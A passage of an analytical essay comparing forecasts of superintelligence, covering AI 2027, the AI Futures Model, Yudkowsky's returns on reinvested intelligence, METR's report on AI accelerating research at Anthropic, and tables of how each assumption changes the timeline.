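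The weather experiments suggest a way to identify what limits a forecast. The limit was partly the old method if a new one does better with the same observations, and partly a lack of information if better observations improve the results of the same method. Neither result is enough to establish the ceiling itself, which requires either repeated cases or a theory of the process that we have reason to trust.

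Political forecasters can't run an election twice from nearly the same starting point, and they have no equations that describe an electorate the way physics describes the air. The best evidence for a ceiling on their accuracy would be if AI systems with different designs and sources all leveled off at the accuracy of the best human teams, and stayed there for years while improving at everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor would then probably be right about irreducible error. An AI first won the Metaculus Cup only a month ago, so it is far too early to tell whether the scores will level off.

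## What each view implies for forecasts of superintelligence

A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive depends on how much better than people a system must be and how fast machines will reach that level. Some of the best-known forecasts base both estimates on the range of ability among humans.

### The human range as a ruler

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a year. For this scenario, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superintelligence as a system whose lead over the best human professional, at every cognitive task, is twice that professional's lead over the median one. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher in the same way, using the best and median researchers at a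 leading AI company. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes a passage from the scenario in which a system called Agent-5 has twice the lead over the greatest human researcher that this researcher has over an ordinary one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the distance between researchers in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher is worth four median ones, the best is two doublings above the median. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best, which is four doublings, and is worth 16 of them. They also describe the superintelligent researcher as "2 doublings more" above the best than the best is above the median. The two versions agree only if the best researcher is worth exactly four median ones. If the best is worth eight, the first version requires a machine worth 64 of the best, and the second requires one worth 32.

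AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original forecast that December, measures the same distances in standard deviations:

machine − best human = 2 × (best human − median human)

If the best human is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the machine must be about 9.3 above it. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ would be that good. Nobody has ever observed such a person, so we can't check what one could do.

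The new model also changes who counts as the median professional. For general superintelligence, it uses the median of everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, supposing they had all trained for the job. Most of them would never have been hired for it, so this probably lowers the median and raises the standard the machine must meet.

It also requires superiority at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, where the original said "every". The change is sensible because no machine could meet the original standard on the problem of the two bags of poker chips, which a person with a pencil can solve exactly. In chess, Carlsen at his best was 682 Elo points above a typical professional, so a superintelligent program would have to be twice as far above Carlsen, or 1,364 points. Stockfish is 774 points above him, a little more than half the required distance, although no person can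 compete with it.

A forecast that defines superintelligence by the gap between the median and best human researchers can give an early date for a fairly modest machine. If the best researcher were only 10 per cent better than the median one, a system 21 per cent better than the best would qualify as a superintelligent researcher. Yudkowsky's Jupiter Brain is much further beyond human ability, and we can infer little about when one of these systems will arrive from a forecast for the other.

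### Two more distances

Suppose machines take four years to improve from the level of the median professional to that of the best. By these definitions, they then have to cover the same distance two more times to reach superintelligence. How long that takes depends on whether their progress speeds up or slows down.

| What happens after the crossing | Crossing took 4 years | Crossing took 6 months |
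|---|---|---|
| Speed stays constant | 8 years | 1 year |
| Speed doubles with each distance | 3 years | 4.5 months |
| Each distance costs twice as much as the one before | 24 years | 3 years |

In the second row, speed has already doubled for the first of the two new distances, so they take two years and one year. In the third, they take eight and 16. If the crossing takes *T* years and each distance takes *b* times as long as the one before, the time remaining is

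*T* × (*b* + *b*²)

The two assumptions in this table, the length of the crossing and the value of *b*, matter equally. Cutting the crossing from four years to six months divides every answer by eight, and so does moving from the last row to the second. We can measure the crossing once it has happened, but we have to guess *b* in advance.

The guess also matters more the further we look. After a four-year crossing, covering ten more distances would take 40 years at constant speed, just under four years if speed doubled with each distance, and 8,184 years if each distance took twice as long as the one before. A forecast of a mind far beyond the AI Futures definition depends almost entirely on *b*. It also depends on the large-room claim, because machines can't advance past the ceiling.

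### From a century to six months

The forecast in *AI 2027* depends almost entirely on its assumption about speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long progress would take if people did all the research with a fixed supply of computing power. They assume that the field will have done about ten years of research, at its 2025 pace, when a machine matches the median researcher at a leading company. Matching the best researcher takes another five years, which raises the total by half. Each further advance of the same size also raises the total by half, so the next two take 7.5 and 11.25 years, or about 19 together.

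That gets people to a superintelligent AI researcher. They would need another 95 years to reach superintelligence at everything else, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.4 years to a million years.

In the simulations, those 114 years shrink to less than six months, if we simply add the median times for the two stages, because the machines do the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that systems as good as the best researchers would make software progress 25 times as fast as people alone, and that superintelligent researchers would make it 250 times as fast. By comparison, if the first five years of human research had been ten, the 19 years would have become 60.

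The estimate of a 25-fold speedup comes largely from small surveys. Researchers who think 30 times as fast would have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that progress would be only seven times as fast. They estimate that having 30 times as many researchers would triple that, and that making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. They then roughly halve the result because copies of one system share the same blind spots. The 2.5 is based on a survey of eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another method gave a total of 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

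Kokotajlo and Lifland get the figure of 250 by extending survey answers about differences between people to machines beyond any person. The human range therefore determines both how fast the machines progress and what level they reach. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

Their fast forecast doesn't depend on the narrow-range claim. They think the best researchers are much better than median ones, because the survey's median answer was that a company of the best would progress 6.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers. They also think it's possible to be far better than the best, by at least a factor of a thousand in choosing experiments alone. The survey is some evidence for the first belief, though only eight people answered it. For the second, they say they see no sharp fall in returns at the top of the human range and no reason to think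 people are near the limit.

### When a wide range speeds things up

The December 2025 model depends more on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI Futures Project asks whether each doubling of research speed would take more or less time than the one before if only taste were improving. Each doubling took about 70 per cent as long as the last in *AI 2027*, but takes 20 per cent longer than the last in the new model's median case.

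In the worked example, if the best researcher's taste is worth four times the median's, each distance is two doublings. If the first distance takes four years to cross, the next two would together take 2.9 years with the old figure and 14 with the new one. The model's own forecasts are faster than the 14-year figure suggests, because computing power keeps growing and coding becomes automated. In 38 per cent of the simulations, each doubling also takes less time than the last.

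Part of the estimate comes from how quickly machines have moved through the human range on various measures. Eli Lifland, who helped design the model, says that how fast machines improve in taste is by far the most important parameter for the last stage. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, he says that replacing Kokotajlo's value for this parameter with his own lengthens the time from automated coding to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

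Alexander thought a wide human range meant a long climb from the village idiot to Einstein. In this model, a wide range does delay a machine's arrival at the top, but it can also make later progress faster. The model measures how fast machines climb in standard deviations, so if the best researchers are worth more relative to median ones, each standard deviation a machine gains is worth more too, and the machine helps more with building the next one.

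Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* also measures ability in standard deviations among people in a profession. Its rough guess is that a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements, raises a system by 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, a machine as good as the best person in a thousand would need about five tenfold increases to become superintelligent by the AI Futures definition. The post gives the 1.2 figure "huge error bars", and nobody knows whether the rate would hold so far beyond the people it is based on.

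### Returns on reinvested thought

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its own intelligence. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor. Whether that reactor's chain reaction grew depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If *k* is ½, one neutron leads to a total of two, counting itself, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is even slightly more than 1, the reaction keeps growing.

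Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Its output grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 with no late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to explain why a small difference in returns, or in how soon they arrive, can completely change the outcome, not to claim that minds behave like uranium.

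One of the three possibilities he then describes for AI is a "fizzle", which happens if returns are poor. In many computing problems, the gain grows only as the logarithm of the work. With logarithms to base 2, 1,000 units of work return about ten units of gain, and reinvesting those ten adds little more than a hundredth of a unit. With returns like these, millions of copies of a great mathematician would achieve only a little more than one copy.

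If *k* is just above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that was already growing exponentially. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. No single system matters much in this case, because the whole world contributes to progress in AI. Even so, Hanson has predicted that the world economy, which now doubles about every twenty years, could eventually double every month to every year.

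Yudkowsky argues that *k* is well above 1, for two reasons. The first is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern people as it did to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't become exponentially harder to produce. The second is that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent. He calls his version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it shares a weakness with the comparison between people and chimpanzees, since much of what people gained came from culture. The second argument is stronger, because human history has no examples of researchers improving their own brains and so can't show what would happen if they did.

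The narrow-range claim plays only a small part in this argument. If a machine has to be about as good as Einstein to improve AI, a narrow range means it will reach that point soon after passing the village idiot. What happens next depends on *k*, which the gap in ability between the village idiot and Einstein doesn't determine.

### What might slow it down

The most concrete objection is that AI research requires experiments, which take time and computing power. If a project spends four fifths of its time on coding and the rest waiting for experiments, even instant coding would make it only five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept a version of this objection and suppose that machines will make coding about a hundred times as fast but software progress only five times as fast.

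Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* examines this problem by holding the computing power for experiments constant. As software improves, it provides more and better AI researchers, who improve it further. But Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from adding computing power, so in its simulations AI labour has to make up for losing that half before overall progress speeds up.

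Experiments can also delay progress without stopping it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because a software improvement can take effect only after someone trains a new system. The change lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. Like Fermi's late neutrons, training makes the same return take longer to arrive.

These models already account for the economists' objection that ideas get harder to find, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland have the human research time grow from 5 years to 19. But even fairly cautious models predict fast progress. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, uses deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research is late 2032, and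 in most of its simulations research output grows at least 300-fold by 2035. It assumes that computing power and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, so a shortage of chips or money would push its dates back.

### The year after GPT-4

In 2023, a reader of *My Childhood Role Model* used Yudkowsky's diagram to make a forecast. The reader assumed that OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already passed the village idiot. On those assumptions, machines had covered the long distance from chimpanzee to village idiot in four years. If Einstein is right next to the village idiot, as in the diagram, an AI as good as Einstein should have followed within about a year. The reader thought this very unlikely and wondered whether Yudkowsky had been wrong.

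The year passed without such a machine. By November 2026, three years and eight months after GPT-4, the best systems had outperformed specialists on some mathematical problems, but no one had shown a system finding a theory like general relativity. If progress was steady and the comparisons with animals are fair, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is at least nine tenths of the distance from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. If progress sped up after 2023, that fraction is larger. Either estimate is much closer to Hofstadter's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

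The comparisons with animals are the weakest part of this argument. GPT-4 knew more than any person and still made mistakes that a child wouldn't. One reply was that progress seems to slow as machines approach human level because we judge weak systems by what they do best and near-human systems by what they still do badly. Yudkowsky conceded in an interview that GPT-4 had stayed near human level for longer than he had imagined.

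His diagram also showed how similar brains are, and it had no dates. To get a forecast from it, readers had to assume that engineers would move through the space of designs at a steady rate. Grace's example of broken rocket cars had already shown why that assumption doesn't follow. The failed prediction therefore counts against the narrow-range claim when we measure distance by the effort needed to build a machine. It isn't evidence against the similarity of brains, or evidence about how much room there is above Einstein.

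### Is AI speeding up AI research?

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence on *k* so far, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic, judged by scores on well-specified tests, is progressing very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with much of the METR report but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

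Outsiders can't check the figure because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying publishing it would help competitors. Critics also point out that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

If the figure is right, it shortens the timeline in the worked example. Suppose machines would have needed four years to cover each distance at the old pace. At twice that pace, they would cover the two remaining distances in four years instead of eight, even if research never sped up again. Repeated doubling would save only one more year.

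A single doubling is consistent with all of Yudkowsky's possibilities except a complete fizzle. METR's finding gives us only one data point, so to tell the remaining possibilities apart, we need to see whether a second doubling comes sooner than the first and whether it comes without a matching increase in computing power.

Other evidence suggests that the help is uneven. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. A month later, though, the AI Futures Project cited preliminary tests in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts in research taste. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, whereas the agents in the two case studies, like most scientists, had no such answers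 to aim for.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents lectures in which Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, predicts much faster gains within a year or two. He expects AI to automate AI research as it has already begun to automate mathematics. The comparison only partly supports his forecast, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on thousands of chips.

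### The dates

These medians come from before METR's November report.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superintelligence, if machines match the best coders in March 2027 | April 2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | More than 99 per cent of AI research automated | Late 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Coding automated at a leading AI company | Mid-2028 |
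| Lifland, April 2026 | Coding automated at a leading AI company | Mid-2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | General AI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is demanding, but well short of superintelligence as the AI Futures Project defines it. The experts expect AI to reach this lower standard about two decades after the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence, so the disagreement is larger than the gap in dates suggests. Part of the disagreement arises because the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Most of the rest probably comes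 from different expectations of how much AI will speed up its own development.

The AI Futures dates have moved a lot. The December 2025 model put the automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, mainly because the forecasters improved how they modelled AI's help with research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because coding systems had improved faster than the forecasters expected.

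By August they had a simpler way to forecast when coding would be automated. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as productive, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that the gain was doubling every five months. He thought coding would be fully automated when programmers were 20 times as productive, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028. If AI were making programmers only 1.2 times as productive, the top of the range in one METR study, the same calculation would put it in about May 2029.

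Lifland and colleagues found that two other methods, based on the revenue of AI companies and on the length of the tasks models can complete, gave similar dates. They find this somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs for all three methods and admit they may have been unconsciously biased.

The forecasts changed again after METR's report. In October, *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, said Kokotajlo put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50 per cent. In November, Mother Jones quoted him as saying that an intelligence explosion seemed likely in 2027 "after all". The AI blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated in 2027 at somewhat under half, and thinks the AI Futures Project goes too far.

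He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. He has a point, because people who already believed the companies would have thought such a report likely, and it should have changed their views little. It should have mattered most to people who had doubted the companies, but they also have the most reason to object to the missing evidence.

The table below shows what each assumption implies and what would count against it. Unless the row says otherwise, the times are for two further distances after a four-year crossing.

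| Assumption | Implied speed | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The human range is narrow in building effort | Machines go from ordinary to best human level within about a year | Machines spend many years between the two across a wide range of tasks, as they have since GPT-4 |
| The human range is wide and speed stays constant | 8 years | Equal gains keep taking less and less time |
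| AI speeds up its own development more with each distance | 3 years | Research pace levels off at about twice its old rate while the systems doing the research keep improving |
| Each distance costs twice as much as the one before, and AI's help doesn't make up for it | 24 years | Machines pass the best researchers and progress continues at the same pace or faster, with no increase in computing power |
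| Experiments are the bottleneck | Progress keeps pace with the supply of computing power | Software improves faster and faster while computing power for experiments stays flat |
| People are already near the ceiling on most tasks | Machines never cover the two distances on those tasks | On most tasks, machines beat the best human teams by more than those teams beat ordinary professionals |
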